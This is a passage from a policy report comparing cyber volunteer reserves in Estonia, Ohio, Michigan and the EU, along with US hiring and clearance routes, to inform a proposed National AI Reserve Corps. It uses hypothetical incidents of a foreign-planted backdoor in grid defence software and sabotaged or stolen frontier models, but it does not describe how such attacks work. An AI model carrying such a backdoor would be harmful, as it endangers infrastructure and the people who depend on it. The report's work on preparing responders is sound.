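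Once volunteers have started work, they must obey lawful orders. A member who damages the League's interests through negligence owes it at most six times the average monthly wage, but this cap does not apply to deliberate damage. Members hurt while helping with a cyber incident can claim compensation. The 2013 study deferred the question of what a hospital or company could recover if a volunteer made its problem worse.

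Confidentiality was the weakest part of the original design. A company normally asks outsiders to sign a non-disclosure agreement before showing them its network, but it may not have time to negotiate one during an attack. Neither the League's law nor the draft procedure required volunteers to keep a victim's business secrets, and the criminal law covered only people who disclosed or used such secrets for commercial purposes or to cause harm. A company might therefore not ask for help if it feared its secrets would reach competitors or the public. Kaska and colleagues recommended a legal duty of confidentiality. For state secrets, they suggested that enough members obtain security clearances in advance, because a clearance could take three months or more.

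### Estonia's national cyber reserve

Estonia later built a second reserve around the volunteers. RIA manages this Cyber Reserve, which dates from 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*. It combines experts from RIA, other state IT agencies and the Defence League's cyber unit. RIA can deploy it when an incident severely disrupts a critical service and the affected organisation cannot fix the problem quickly. In RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia 2025* (2025), the agency's cyber security chief, Gert Auväärt, wrote that RIA had already activated the reserve three times.

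Three activations are few for a country that recorded 6,515 incidents with a real impact in 2024 alone, a figure that Huismans and colleagues cite. Even if all three had happened that year, the reserve would have responded to fewer than one incident in 2,000. Most of the incidents were presumably small enough for the victim or RIA's ordinary staff to handle. One would expect few activations from a reserve with strict conditions, but they leave Estonia with little experience of how the reserve performs under pressure.

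RIA makes up for this with a large exercise every year. RIA's *In the worst case, we could be without electricity for days* describes the 2025 exercise, which brought together nearly 200 experts from almost ten organisations, including Elering, the electricity transmission operator. In the scenario, an attacker had apparently broken into an organisation's IT systems and might be able to reach the grid's controls. Participants had to make decisions in real time, weighing the security of the system against the risk of a blackout. Ministries and the Government Office also took part, so the technicians who would carry out a shutdown practised with the officials who would have to authorise it.

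The exercise closely resembles the case of the suspect AI system on the American power grid. RIA could turn it into an AI exercise by making the grid's own defensive software the suspect system. Finding participants would be harder. Huismans and colleagues note that Estonia's defence ministry sees the low level of AI expertise in the institutions it governs as a lasting problem.

Estonia's reserve has more than 100 experts, but not all of them are extra capacity. Those who already work for the Information System Authority (RIA) would be handling the incident anyway, and those from other state agencies would leave gaps at those agencies. Borrowing specialists from other agencies helps when one organisation is in trouble. If several agencies were attacked on the same day, most of the extra help would come from volunteers from private companies, whose employers might be under attack too.

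### Ohio and Michigan

Ohio created its Cyber Reserve by law in October 2019 to supplement the National Guard, which the state had sent in after a cyberattack locked the city of Akron's financial accounts. The state vets the reserve's civilian members before they join. The military cannot call them up for active service, and they deploy only for cyber missions and related training, according to Route Fifty's *Ohio Establishes ‘Cyber Reserve’ to Combat Ransomware* (2019).

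Ohio's cyber reserve is part of the state's organised militia, under the adjutant general, who also commands the state's National Guard. Under the statute in Justia's *2020 Ohio Revised Code* (2020), members train as unpaid volunteers. When the governor calls them to state active duty, they serve as civilian members of the militia and the state pays them at rates set by the adjutant general. Unlike recruits to the proposed CISA reserve, Ohio's members have an official status all year, so they can train with the organisation before an incident.

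The reserve mainly serves local governments and critical infrastructure. A state official told Route Fifty that businesses and individuals could also ask for help, and that the governor's office would consider their requests. Between incidents, teams look for weaknesses in eligible municipalities' systems, and members mentor high school cyber clubs, according to the Ohio National Guard's *State Defense Force*.

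Sixteen months passed before the Ohio Cyber Reserve's first deployment, in February 2021, which involved a single volunteer. Hayter (2021), in *Ohio Cyber Reserve member first to be deployed in cybersecurity response*, says only that the volunteer helped an undisclosed government agency. The Ohio National Guard (2021) kept the location, scope and type of attack confidential, but the Sentinel-Tribune, a local newspaper, reported that it was a ransomware attack on the state government. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Keeping the victim's name secret probably makes other agencies more willing to ask for help, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reserve helped.

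The reserve had about 40 members at the time. DVIDS's *Ohio Cyber Reserve members train to assist with cybersecurity issues*, an undated article from the US military's media service, puts the number at about 50, in groups based in Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati. All members must eventually complete a course on assessing an organisation's security. This suits a team whose regular work is prevention, and members can carry out assessments in years when the governor doesn't call them up.

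Strict activation rules can leave a reserve unused, as happened in Michigan. The state set up its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 and at first could deploy it only if the governor declared a state of emergency. Cyberattacks that badly hurt a town or school district seldom justify such a declaration, so the volunteers trained for years without being deployed. A 2017 law dropped the condition and let the state's technology department send volunteers to local governments, schools, non-profits and businesses that asked for them.

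The Michigan law also addresses several problems that the Estonian study had identified. Volunteers consent to a background check and sign a contract with the department, promising to protect clients' confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. They are not state employees, but the law generally shields them from lawsuits over their work on a deployment unless they are grossly negligent. An AI reserve could use nearly the same contract, but its volunteers would find it much harder to avoid conflicts of interest. Many people who could help a town have no stake in its computer network, whereas few people understand a frontier model without having worked for its developer or a rival.

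### The EU's reserve of companies

The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which relies on services that private security companies promise in advance rather than on individual recruits. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve, and in August 2025 the European Commission gave it €36 million over three years to do so. That is less than €450,000 per year for each of the 27 member states, so the reserve can help with a few serious incidents but could hardly support the whole Union through a prolonged attack.

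ENISA chooses the companies through public procurement. They must show technical competence and integrity, protect sensitive information, employ people with security clearances where a country requires them, and work at short notice in the languages of the countries they offer to serve. Together they must be able to cover every member state. Much of the checking that Estonia does through personal recommendations therefore happens at the company level, and each company is responsible for the people it sends.

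National authorities that manage cyber crises, national incident-response teams and the team that protects the EU's own institutions can apply to the reserve, but a hospital or power company cannot. Countries outside the EU can also apply if they take part in the Digital Europe funding programme and their agreement provides for it. ENISA must answer a member state within 48 hours. If several requests arrive at once, it ranks them by the severity of the incident, the type of organisation affected, the likely harm, the risk that the incident will spread across borders, and what the applicant has already done to help itself.

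The EU makes sensible use of responders it has paid for but doesn't need. If a company's reserved hours aren't used for incidents, the company spends them on prevention, for example by testing an organisation's defences. Ohio's volunteers do something similar when they visit municipalities. An AI reserve could use spare hours to test the models that hospitals or grid operators already use. The testers would also learn how those systems normally behave, which would help them recognise a fault later.

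### A hospital on a Friday night

Suppose an attack disables a large hospital's network at ten o'clock on a Friday night. The staff lose access to patient records and switch to paper. The table shows how each system would handle the hospital's request. The Estonian column is based on the 2013 draft procedure, on the assumption that the final version is similar.

| | Estonia | Ohio | Another EU country |
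|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the hospital asks | RIA | The state, which refers the request to the governor's office | The national incident-response team |
| Who decides | RIA decides whether it needs help, then the Defence League's commander decides whether to give it | The governor | ENISA, after the national team applies |
| Who comes | Volunteers from the cyber unit | Members of the Cyber Reserve, perhaps with the National Guard | Employees of a security company |
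| Legal basis | The Estonian Defence League Act | Ohio's militia law and an order to state active duty | A contract signed in advance and an agreement with the national authority |
| Who pays them | They are unpaid, though the League may compensate them for unpaid leave | The state | The company, from EU funds |
| What might keep them away | Their employers need them | The governor's office puts another request first | ENISA ranks other requests higher |

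If a cyberattack hit a hospital on a Friday night, Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) could call people who had practised with it a few months earlier, so help might arrive on Saturday morning. But a volunteer who runs security at another hospital might stay there in case the attack spread. In Ohio, the response would depend largely on whether anyone in the governor's office could assess a request that night. A private hospital might also have to compete for help with a city whose emergency services were down.

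Under the EU's 48-hour limit, ENISA would have until ten on Sunday night to answer. It could answer much sooner, and the hospital would rank fairly high because EU law treats large hospitals as essential. Even so, the national team would need to send its own people or hire a local firm for the first night. Because Estonia belongs to the EU, RIA could start with the volunteers and ask ENISA for a company to replace them when they had to return to work on Monday.

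### Volunteers or companies

A company has a stronger obligation to respond than a volunteer does. If one employee is ill or busy, it can send another, whereas an Estonian commander who loses a volunteer with a rare skill may have nobody else to call. The company also supplies insurance, equipment and a manager who is responsible for the work. But the government has to pay the company even in years with few incidents.

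Volunteers cost far less and can include people who work for no security company, such as a university researcher or a bank's engineer. Kaska and colleagues point out that the Estonian unit's value goes beyond its formal activities, because members who train and work together build the trust and informal contacts needed in a major incident. A contract with a company does not create such a network across rival organisations.

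Neither design prevents the same specialist from being counted twice. A security company may have sold the same specialists' time to private clients, who will all call at once if software they all use fails. One person could also appear in both kinds of reserve, as a Defence League volunteer and on her employer's EU team. Buyers of cyber services can reduce the risk by signing up many companies, because the industry is large. In AI, a government that hired five firms to investigate frontier models might find that they all relied on the same few dozen experts. It would have to ask each firm for names and check how many of those people the firm had already promised to someone else.

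A mixture of specialist organisations and individual volunteers looks most practical for AI. A government could reserve the services of a few organisations for the first days, when it must be sure of getting help, and call on volunteers for rarer skills. Estonia's rule that only citizens may respond would weaken such a reserve by excluding the many foreign nationals who work at frontier companies. Requiring citizenship only for work that needs a security clearance would make more sense.

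### Access to a developer's systems

Cyber responders do most of their work on systems that the victim controls. The hospital in the example can give them passwords and let them copy its hard disks and disconnect its servers. They can usually begin once the hospital consents.

Now suppose that the network is working but an AI system that ranks emergency patients has started putting dangerously ill people at the bottom of the list. The hospital rents the system from a developer, which runs it on its own computers. The responders could switch the hospital to manual ranking at once and save its records of what the system received and recommended. Those records might show when the errors began, but probably not why. The developer may have changed the model, an attacker may have tampered with it, or the hospital may have started entering its data in a new format.

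To tell these explanations apart, the responders might need information and help that the hospital's consent does not cover. They might need the developer's update records, internal test results and previous version of the model. They would want to know whether other hospitals had the same problem, but the developer might be the only one able to see that, and those hospitals' records contain private medical data. They might also need the engineers who built the system, who could explain in ten minutes what an outsider could spend days working out.

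Responders have only the powers of whoever sends them, so activating a reserve does not solve the problem. Since July 2024 the Defence League has had the powers of the authority that invites it, within the limits of the task. If RIA could legally demand a developer's logs, its volunteers could presumably do so too. If it could not, calling up 100 volunteers would not change that. The EU's contractors also depend on what the national authority and the victim can give them, and both may be unable to obtain access from a developer based in another country.

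Developers would also have good reasons to hesitate. A model's weights may be worth billions, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The Estonian study raised the risk that a victim's secrets will reach competitors. That risk is more serious here because many of the people qualified to examine one frontier company's model work for another. Responders can investigate some incidents without receiving the weights. The developer could let them send test questions to the model, or have its own engineers run the tests while the responders watch. But the second method is unsuitable if the responders suspect someone inside the company.

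Governments and developers therefore have to settle the terms of access before an incident. They could agree on which logs the company will keep and for how long, who will answer the telephone at night, and where outsiders may examine a model under supervision. Responders could sign confidentiality agreements when they join the reserve. Each company would also need to set aside a few engineers to help investigators, since a faulty model would bring calls from all its customers at once. Employers in Estonia were likely to want a clause releasing them in a crisis, and AI developers would probably ask for one too. Governments could refuse them that exemption by law, but probably not in a voluntary agreement.

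If the hospital had instead downloaded an openly published model and run it on its own machines, it could give responders the weights that night, and they could test them without anyone else's permission. But they might find no central record of how other users' copies had behaved, and the developer could not repair or switch off those copies. The responders would have to trace the other hospitals that used the model and warn them one by one, which RIA and other national cyber agencies already know how to do.

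## How the US government hires and clears outside experts now

Without a reserve corps, a US agency that wants outside AI specialists has to hire them one at a time or buy their services from a contractor. Suppose it wants two US citizens to examine the suspect AI system on the power grid. One is an engineer at a frontier AI company who looks for hidden faults in models, and the other is a university researcher who studies attacks on machine learning. The agency needs a legal way to bring them in, and part of the work requires security clearances, which neither has.

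### Three ways to hire

O'Brien and colleagues examined three routes that avoid the usual open competition for federal jobs: assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, expert and consultant appointments, and a group of appointments known as Schedule A.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone from another institution, and it suits the researcher well. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profits can lend people. The researcher must have worked for the university for at least 90 days. The researcher, the university and the agency then sign an agreement for up to two years, which all three can agree to extend by up to two more. Agencies can cover all, some or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's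 *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, so the university could keep paying the researcher's full salary.

The agreement takes time to arrange, especially if the agency and the university have never made one before and their lawyers have to settle the terms. The university can also end the assignment at any time, and the regulations call for 30 days' notice only "where possible". One academic told researchers at the Institute for Law & AI that universities can be hard to persuade even in ordinary times and with plenty of warning.

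The engineer can't use this route because for-profit companies are not eligible. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company employees, but it helps only if she is needed at the Pentagon.

Nearly every agency has the authority from Congress to appoint her as an expert or consultant instead, regardless of who employs her. Pay was capped at about $163,000 a year in 2025, which is low by her standards. But OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay*, guidance from the federal personnel office, allows experts to work unpaid if they agree in writing beforehand, and an unpaid expert may keep drawing her company salary.

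The obstacle for the engineer is the kind of work she would do. According to *Appointment of Consultants to FACA*, from GSA, the agency that runs much of the government's purchasing, experts and consultants may not do the work of regular employees, fill in during staff shortages, make final decisions on substantive policy or serve in the chain of command. An agency with no AI specialists could appoint her to look for a backdoor. CAISI, the federal team that tests AI models, would know best how to use her but might not be able to appoint her, because its own staff already do that work. Its lawyers could perhaps define a task that nobody on the staff can perform, but they would have to do so for each person, and agencies' internal watchdogs do check such appointments.

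Schedule A avoids this problem. It lists job categories that the personnel office lets agencies fill without the usual examination of candidates. One category covers any "critical hiring need", including work that regular staff already do. Under it, the engineer could join CAISI's testers for 30 days, extendable once by another 30. Another category, for university faculty, would let the researcher serve up to 130 working days a year without an agreement with his university.

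Under Schedule A the agency has to pay the full federal salary and can't share the cost with an employer. This hardly matters in a short emergency, because two months' basic salary is about $27,000 even at the top of the standard pay scale. The company could probably also keep paying the engineer if the agency made her a special government employee, a status for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. The 60-day limit is a bigger drawback, since replacing the grid's defensive system could easily take longer.

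The Institute for Law & AI report says that even these routes routinely take three to six months. That figure comes from the Partnership for Public Service, which gives it as the average for Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments and adds that some take a year. There is less evidence for the other two routes. The report suggests that an agency might make a critical-need appointment in days or a couple of weeks, but this is an informed guess. Getting building passes, computers and accounts normally takes a few more weeks. An understaffed personnel office may also struggle to judge candidates, particularly good independent researchers without advanced degrees.

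### From questionnaire to clearance

Most classified work in an AI emergency would require a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Some intelligence is also labeled "sensitive compartmented information", which requires further approval to access. Clearance holders may see information at their level only if they need it for their job.

Once an agency sponsors the researcher, he fills in a long questionnaire about his life and gives his fingerprints. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, checks records and may interview his family, friends, colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator then compares the findings with national guidelines on matters such as foreign contacts and drug use. Some agencies also require a polygraph. From April to June 2026, DCSA sent back 2.9% of applications, often for missing fingerprints or incomplete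 forms, and these took an average of 12.5 days to correct.

According to the Institute for Law & AI report, a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with compartmented access takes at least six months and often a year or more. The times in official figures from 2025 and 2026 are mostly a little shorter. The government-wide figures in the table come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting. DCSA gave the contractor figures to an industry committee, and the trade website ClearanceJobs reported them in *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and an update.

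| Average days from start to decision | Secret level | Top Secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, July to September 2025 | 109 | 220 |
| Whole government, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Contractors, October to December 2025 | 156 | 227 |
| Contractors, latest figures | 197 | 243 |
| Official target | 40 | 75 |

The government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide to how long a mid-career specialist would wait. The contractor figures, about six and a half months for a Secret clearance and eight months for a Top Secret clearance, are probably closer. By those figures, the report's estimates still look about right, though a year now seems too long for a typical case.

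The government-wide averages also leave out the slowest tenth of cases. When the council began counting every case, the average Top Secret-level investigation in April to June 2026 rose from 67 days to 82. An AI researcher with co-authors in several countries seems more likely than most applicants to fall into that slowest tenth. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also warned of significant problems with the data, and *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment site, says GAO found 86% of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate.

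O'Brien and colleagues suggest paying for more investigators to speed up clearances for AI specialists, but more adjudicators might help more. In the latest contractor figures, the investigation for a Top Secret clearance takes 97 days and the adjudicators' decision afterwards takes 126. DCSA's backlog of cases grew by about a fifth in the spring of 2026, so investigations may slow down again.

### Interim clearances and transfers

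An agency can let someone start sooner with an interim clearance, now called temporary eligibility. If an initial check finds nothing worrying, the agency grants access while the full investigation continues. One interviewee said the Pentagon had cut this first step to days or weeks. The eCFR rules for contractors' staff normally limit temporary eligibility to a year, and officials can withdraw it with no right of appeal. A temporary Secret clearance does not cover nuclear weapons data or communications security. Whoever controls a compartmented programme decides whether to accept a temporary Top Secret clearance. Some agencies restrict people with temporary clearances so tightly that they can do little useful work.

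The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of new federal workers start on a preliminary decision, before the full vetting process is complete, although only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. In April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 11 days for Secret-level posts and 24 days for Top Secret-level posts. They let people begin work but don't by themselves give access to classified files.

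Suppose the engineer gets a Top Secret clearance through the Department of Energy, and the FBI then needs her. Agencies are meant to accept one another's clearances. The Pentagon accepts transfers between its own organisations in about two days, but the council has no figure for the rest of the government. People interviewed for the Institute for Law & AI report described waits of weeks or months, even when the new job required the same level of clearance or a lower one. A reserve that lends people to several agencies would need those agencies to agree in advance to accept its clearances.

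### Cost, drug use and citizenship

A first Top Secret clearance cost the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000 when the report came out, and more if the case was complicated or urgent. At that price, clearing 200 reservists would cost about $1 million, less than the yearly cost of three full-time posts in the proposed CISA reserve.

Past drug use excludes some applicants and deters others. At the time of the report, agencies often rejected people who had used illegal drugs in the previous 365 days, and federal law counted marijuana as illegal even in states that allowed it. The national guidelines set no fixed period, so some agencies overlook use from several years ago while others tolerate almost none. An engineer who used marijuana in California last winter could apply next winter, if someone recruits her before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to agree on shorter periods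 and clearer waivers. The law would still stop agencies from clearing current users.

The citizenship requirement excludes many more people. In 2022, 59% of new AI-related doctorates from US institutions went to people who were not US citizens. The Code of Federal Regulations allows contractors a narrow exception, called a limited access authorisation, in "rare circumstances" when a foreign national has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. It does not cover Top Secret material, intelligence or communications security, and foreign nationals can't receive interim clearances. The exception might let a foreign engineer see a few Secret documents about a damaged model, but not intelligence about who damaged it.

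### Contracts signed before an emergency

The engineer could also stay on her company's payroll while the company sells the government her time. Choosing a supplier through ordinary purchasing can take up to two years, but an agency can do most of this work in advance with a standing contract. This is usually an indefinite-delivery contract, which settles the terms and the eligible firms but leaves open how much the agency will buy and when. Setting one up normally takes several months or more, because the agency has to define the work, compare bids and agree on terms with each firm. After that, it needs only a task order for each job. Experts interviewed for the report said this takes weeks, or at worst a month or two.

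A wait of several weeks would still leave an agency without outside experts in the first days of the grid emergency. The agency could avoid most of that wait by keeping named specialists on retainer, with clearances and passes ready, and paying them only for the hours they work. The emergency agency FEMA already signs advance contracts for disaster supplies and services.

If no such contract exists, an agency facing "unusual and compelling urgency" can skip open competition, and a rival firm's protest doesn't suspend the work. The agency might also redirect an existing contract, since many intelligence contracts allow the task to change. But the large government-wide technology contract that O'Brien and colleagues looked at is mainly for modernising computer systems, and its suppliers may have few people who can search a frontier model for sabotage.

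For classified work, the company itself needs a clearance. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, reports that a company can't apply for one without a sponsor, that DCSA sends back 67% of applications as incomplete, and that the agency publishes no expected processing time. According to eCFR, the company must also have cleared senior officers and not be under too much foreign control. A large firm with defence contracts has probably done all this already, but a 20-person company that evaluates AI models may not have.

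Another rule makes it harder for contractors to prepare for an emergency. They must limit clearance requests to the minimum their contracts require and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A company that requested clearances for 30 engineers in case of an AI incident might break this rule. The requests would be much easier to justify if its contract required 30 cleared people on call, so an agency that wants a standby team should write the number into the contract.

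Contractors may not exercise discretion on the government's behalf. The engineer's team could investigate the grid system and recommend shutting it down, but an official would have to decide whether to press the grid operators to do so, which region to help first and whether to accuse the invading state in public. Contractors may assess another contractor's work only under close supervision, which could matter if the system's developer also sells to the government. Federal guidance tells agencies to set up the approval process beforehand, so the contract should name an official who can approve decisions at night.

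### Preparing people in advance

An agency could start all of this now, before an incident. It could sign an agreement with the researcher's university, appoint the engineer as an expert, sponsor both of them for clearances, issue them passes and computers, and train them in how the agency works. They would then return to their ordinary jobs on what O'Brien and colleagues call "zero-hour" status, with no regular hours until the agency called. An expert who works only when needed can stay on the agency's rolls indefinitely. The researcher's agreement would need renewing after two years, and after four continuous years he would have to return to his university for at least 12 months.

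Keeping people cleared has become simpler. In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering most of the periodic reinvestigations that cleared workers used to face every few years. Automated checks now run continuously and alert officials to possible problems. The personnel office could create a Schedule A category for AI emergencies without waiting for Congress, perhaps with a limit longer than 60 days, but it couldn't raise pay much because the law largely fixes federal salaries.

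The National Defense Executive Reserve, a list of industry volunteers set up during the Cold War, was supposed to supply company executives to the government in a national emergency. A 1983 audit found too few members, very little money, uneven training and vague job assignments. The government never activated the reserve, and no agency has a unit today, although the law that permits one is still in force. The reserve's vague assignments are another reason to give each AI reservist a named agency and a definite job.

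Some problems would remain no matter how early the agency started. The university could refuse to release the researcher in an emergency, and his assignment would end automatically if he changed employers. The engineer's company might need her to check its own models for the same fault. Her expert appointment would also bar her from doing regular employees' work unless the agency moved her to another hiring route. The agency couldn't settle every conflict of interest beforehand, because nobody can know whose model will be involved until an incident happens.

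### Work that needs no clearance

O'Brien and colleagues would give specialists security clearances in advance, even if they never end up using classified information, because nobody can predict what an emergency will require. That is sensible for a core team, but much of the technical work in their own scenarios may not need classified access.

In the power grid case, grid operators would supply the logs, and the developer would supply the model and its training history. This material is commercially sensitive but not normally classified, so specialists without clearances could do most of the search for the backdoor and its trigger. The classified part would mostly be intelligence about the invading state, including evidence that it planted the backdoor. If that intelligence contained a clue to the trigger, a cleared colleague might turn it into test inputs without revealing the source,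 provided the agency that collected it agreed.

With a military warning system that raises false alarms, by contrast, the sensors, data and alert rules would probably all be classified, so people without clearances could do little more than suggest methods or practise on a harmless copy. A stolen model falls between these two cases. Its developer could give evaluators a copy to test, but information about the thieves might come from spies or intercepted messages. If the tests showed that the model gave real help with a biological weapon, officials might classify the results and shut out the evaluators who had produced them.

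For incidents in civilian systems, an agency could probably give most of the technical work to people without clearances, which would also let foreign nationals take part. The agency would still have to vet them, because anyone who handles a model's weights could copy those weights. But a preliminary decision takes 11 days, compared with six months for a clearance. A small cleared group could work beside them, handle the intelligence and brief the officials in charge. The two groups would need to practise together, because a specialist asked to run a strange test without being told why might otherwise lose a day arguing about it.

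## The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

A US agency can already appoint outside specialists, get them security clearances and leave them in their ordinary jobs until it needs them, but each agency has to do this for itself. In November 2025, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a National AI Reserve Corps, which would give this work to a single office that could lend the same specialists to whichever agency had an emergency. The corps is one of six recommendations in their Institute for Law & AI report, alongside standing contracts and clearance reform, and the only one they think might be enough without the others.

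### How the corps would work

The corps would draw on companies, universities, federally funded research centres, non-profits and independent researchers. An office inside a federal body would run it, perhaps under an official called the National AI Incident Coordinator. The office would recruit people by skill, sponsor their security clearances, handle the ethics rules and organise training. The plan is to clear every member in advance. Only citizens can hold clearances, so foreign researchers could not join unless the office added a section for members without them.

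O'Brien and colleagues would first have each agency list its own AI security experts, with their clearances and any second field such as biology, and send the list to the federal personnel office. An agency that found three good evaluators on its own staff could then ask the reserve for other skills.

When an incident began, an agency would ask the office for reservists. The office would consult the National Security Council and the White House science office, then choose whom to send. The reservists would serve as special government employees. Anyone who unexpectedly passed the 130-day limit would keep that status until the 365-day period ended, so reservists would not have to leave in the middle of a long emergency.

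The proposal leaves Congress to decide what justifies an activation. Michigan's cyber volunteers trained for years without a deployment because their threshold was too high, but if the threshold were very low, employers would soon lose patience with frequent call-ups. One workable rule would let the coordinator call up five or six people for a week at an agency's request and require White House approval for anything larger.

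Pay is harder to settle. The simplest option is to pay reservists the ordinary federal salary for each day of service. According to Mahmood, the main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year in 2025, while the median pay of software engineers at AI companies is above $500,000. Over a two-month activation, an engineer on that median would lose at least $50,000. Congress could authorise higher pay or a capped stipend. O'Brien and colleagues also want the government to encourage employers to make up the difference and let reservists keep earning shares, as far as the law allows. The largest AI companies could easily afford the difference, about $1.5 million for 30 reservists, but their paying it would create a conflict of interest.

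The reservists would also have job protection similar to that of military reservists. Congress would probably have to legislate for this, as it did for the National Disaster Medical System. O'Brien and colleagues prefer legislation anyway, mainly because it would allow higher pay. The hiring clause could be very short, like the one Congress passed in 2022 to let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts. A Schedule A category would be quicker than legislation, though a new programme office would probably still need Congress's agreement.

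A dedicated budget would cover pay and training. Agencies that borrowed reservists could reimburse the office, and disaster funds might help once the president had declared an emergency. But an agency that must reimburse the office from its own budget may put off calling for help while the signs are still ambiguous. The office could avoid this by covering the first week or two itself.

### Which agency should run it

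The Institute for Law & AI report compares four possible hosts.

| Host | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Its prestige could attract leading experts, and it has housed technical teams before, such as the US Digital Service | It has little capacity to hire people or run operations, and a new president might drop the programme |
| Department of Energy | It employs many scientists, has long worked with universities and companies, and helps to protect the power grid | Emergency response is not its main mission |
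| Department of Homeland Security | It has legal powers over emergencies, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and already runs a surge force | Its resources are tied up elsewhere, and its reputation may put recruits off |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | It houses CAISI, which understands both the likely crises and the specialists they would require | CAISI is small, has a heavy workload and has little experience of crises |

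Homeland Security would be the natural choice based on experience alone. But several researchers at frontier AI companies told interviewers that they, and probably their colleagues, would be less likely to work for a programme under that department. They cited its reputation for bureaucracy and objected to some of its work. A few interviews cannot show how common this view is, but the corps needs volunteers from a small group of people with plenty of other options, and it would be unwise to choose a host that puts some of them off.

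The agency that hosts the corps does not have to be the one that manages the emergency. Energy or NIST could recruit and train the reservists and lend them to Homeland Security when an incident required Homeland Security's powers. Energy looks like the better host because it has its own clearance system and its Nuclear Emergency Support Team already sends laboratory scientists to nuclear incidents, which gives it more emergency experience than its main mission suggests. Some researchers might still refuse an assignment to Homeland Security, so the office should ask them when they join whether they would accept one.

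### Earlier and rival proposals

The idea of a part-time reserve of technologists is several years older than this proposal. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, recommended a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. Under the plan in NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, members would have spent at least 38 days a year teaching, advising and developing software across the government. This matches a military reservist's commitment of one weekend a month and two weeks a year. The commission thought that pay deterred technologists from government jobs less than the belief, too often correct, that they would have little meaningful work and outdated tools.

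Two members of the House, the Republican Tony Gonzales and the Democrat Robin Kelly, then proposed something similar in the U.S. Congress' *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021). They introduced the bill in July 2021, and ProPublica (2021) lists no action on it after its referral to a committee. Gonzales introduced another version in January 2023. According to LegiPlex's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023), reservists would have signed up for three years, served at least 30 days a year and earned up to $10,000 a year. Anyone who turned down an appointment or failed to complete the work would have faced a fine. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, would have managed the corps and lent its members to other agencies. According to the Office of Congresswoman Robin Kelly, reservists could also have obtained security clearances, and the Labor Department would have written rules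 to keep their ordinary jobs open.

A third version followed in June 2023 and included $30 million. LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) shows that the bill went to two committees and advanced no further. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3855 Introduced* (2023) reports that neither Gonzales nor any of the six cosponsors sat on the committee with primary responsibility for the bill. That may be why it stalled, since sponsors outside a committee have little say over which bills it takes up.

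In *China's Sputnik moment*, a July 2026 opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, Siskind (2026) likened Chinese AI models to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. An alternative headline was about whether President Trump's AI talent reserve would succeed where the last one had stalled. The National Digital Reserve Corps best fits that description because all three of its bills stalled in committee during the Biden administration.

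The terms of the 2023 bill would have suited AI specialists poorly. It offered $10,000 for thirty days, or $333 a day, which is less than half the top federal rate. An engineer at a frontier AI company would have given up far more than that in salary and also risked a fine.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, published Mahmood's plan for a Tech Force Reserve in March 2026. The reserve would add part-time members to the U.S. Tech Force, the federal recruiting programme. They too would be special government employees, so they could keep their private-sector jobs. Mahmood suggests a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon to cover pay and clearances, or a smaller one that the defence secretary could begin under existing powers. The reserve's main purpose is to help the Pentagon use AI for more than administrative work, and emergencies are at most a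 secondary one. The budget reflects this, since $100 million would cover clearances and a full 130 days' pay at the top federal rate for nearly 1,000 people.

*America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a reserve closer to the National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would be experts from industry or universities who already held clearances and could enter government service at short notice in a crisis. The group wants Congress to write the reserve into the annual defence law, arguing that one created by executive action, like the one the White House ordered in June 2026, has no dedicated funding and no legal basis to outlast a change of president.

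| Proposal | Main purpose | Time commitment | Money and legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Reserve Digital Corps (2021) | Teaching, advice and software development | At least 38 days a year | Part-time members of new digital corps in each agency |
| National Digital Reserve Corps Act (2023) | Digital and cybersecurity work | At least 30 days a year for three years | A law, with $30 million in the June version |
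| National AI Reserve Corps (2025) | AI emergencies | Up to 130 days a year, when activated | Preferably a law and a dedicated budget |
| Tech Force Reserve (2026) | Military use of AI | Up to 130 days a year | $100 million for a pilot, or existing powers for a smaller one |
| Cleared AI Talent Reserve (2026) | National security crises | At short notice in a crisis | The annual defence law |

A law makes a reserve harder to abolish, but it cannot keep one operating by itself. The National Defense Executive Reserve is still authorized by law but has no units. Congress would do more to sustain an AI reserve by giving a named office a yearly budget and requiring it to report how many people had trained.

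The two digital corps had an advantage over the emergency reserves because their members worked in an agency for 30 or 38 days a year and got to know its staff and systems, which a reservist who waits for a crisis may never do. An AI reserve could get some of this benefit by asking members for perhaps ten paid days a year, which they could spend on exercises and on testing models the government already uses.

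### A usable exercise

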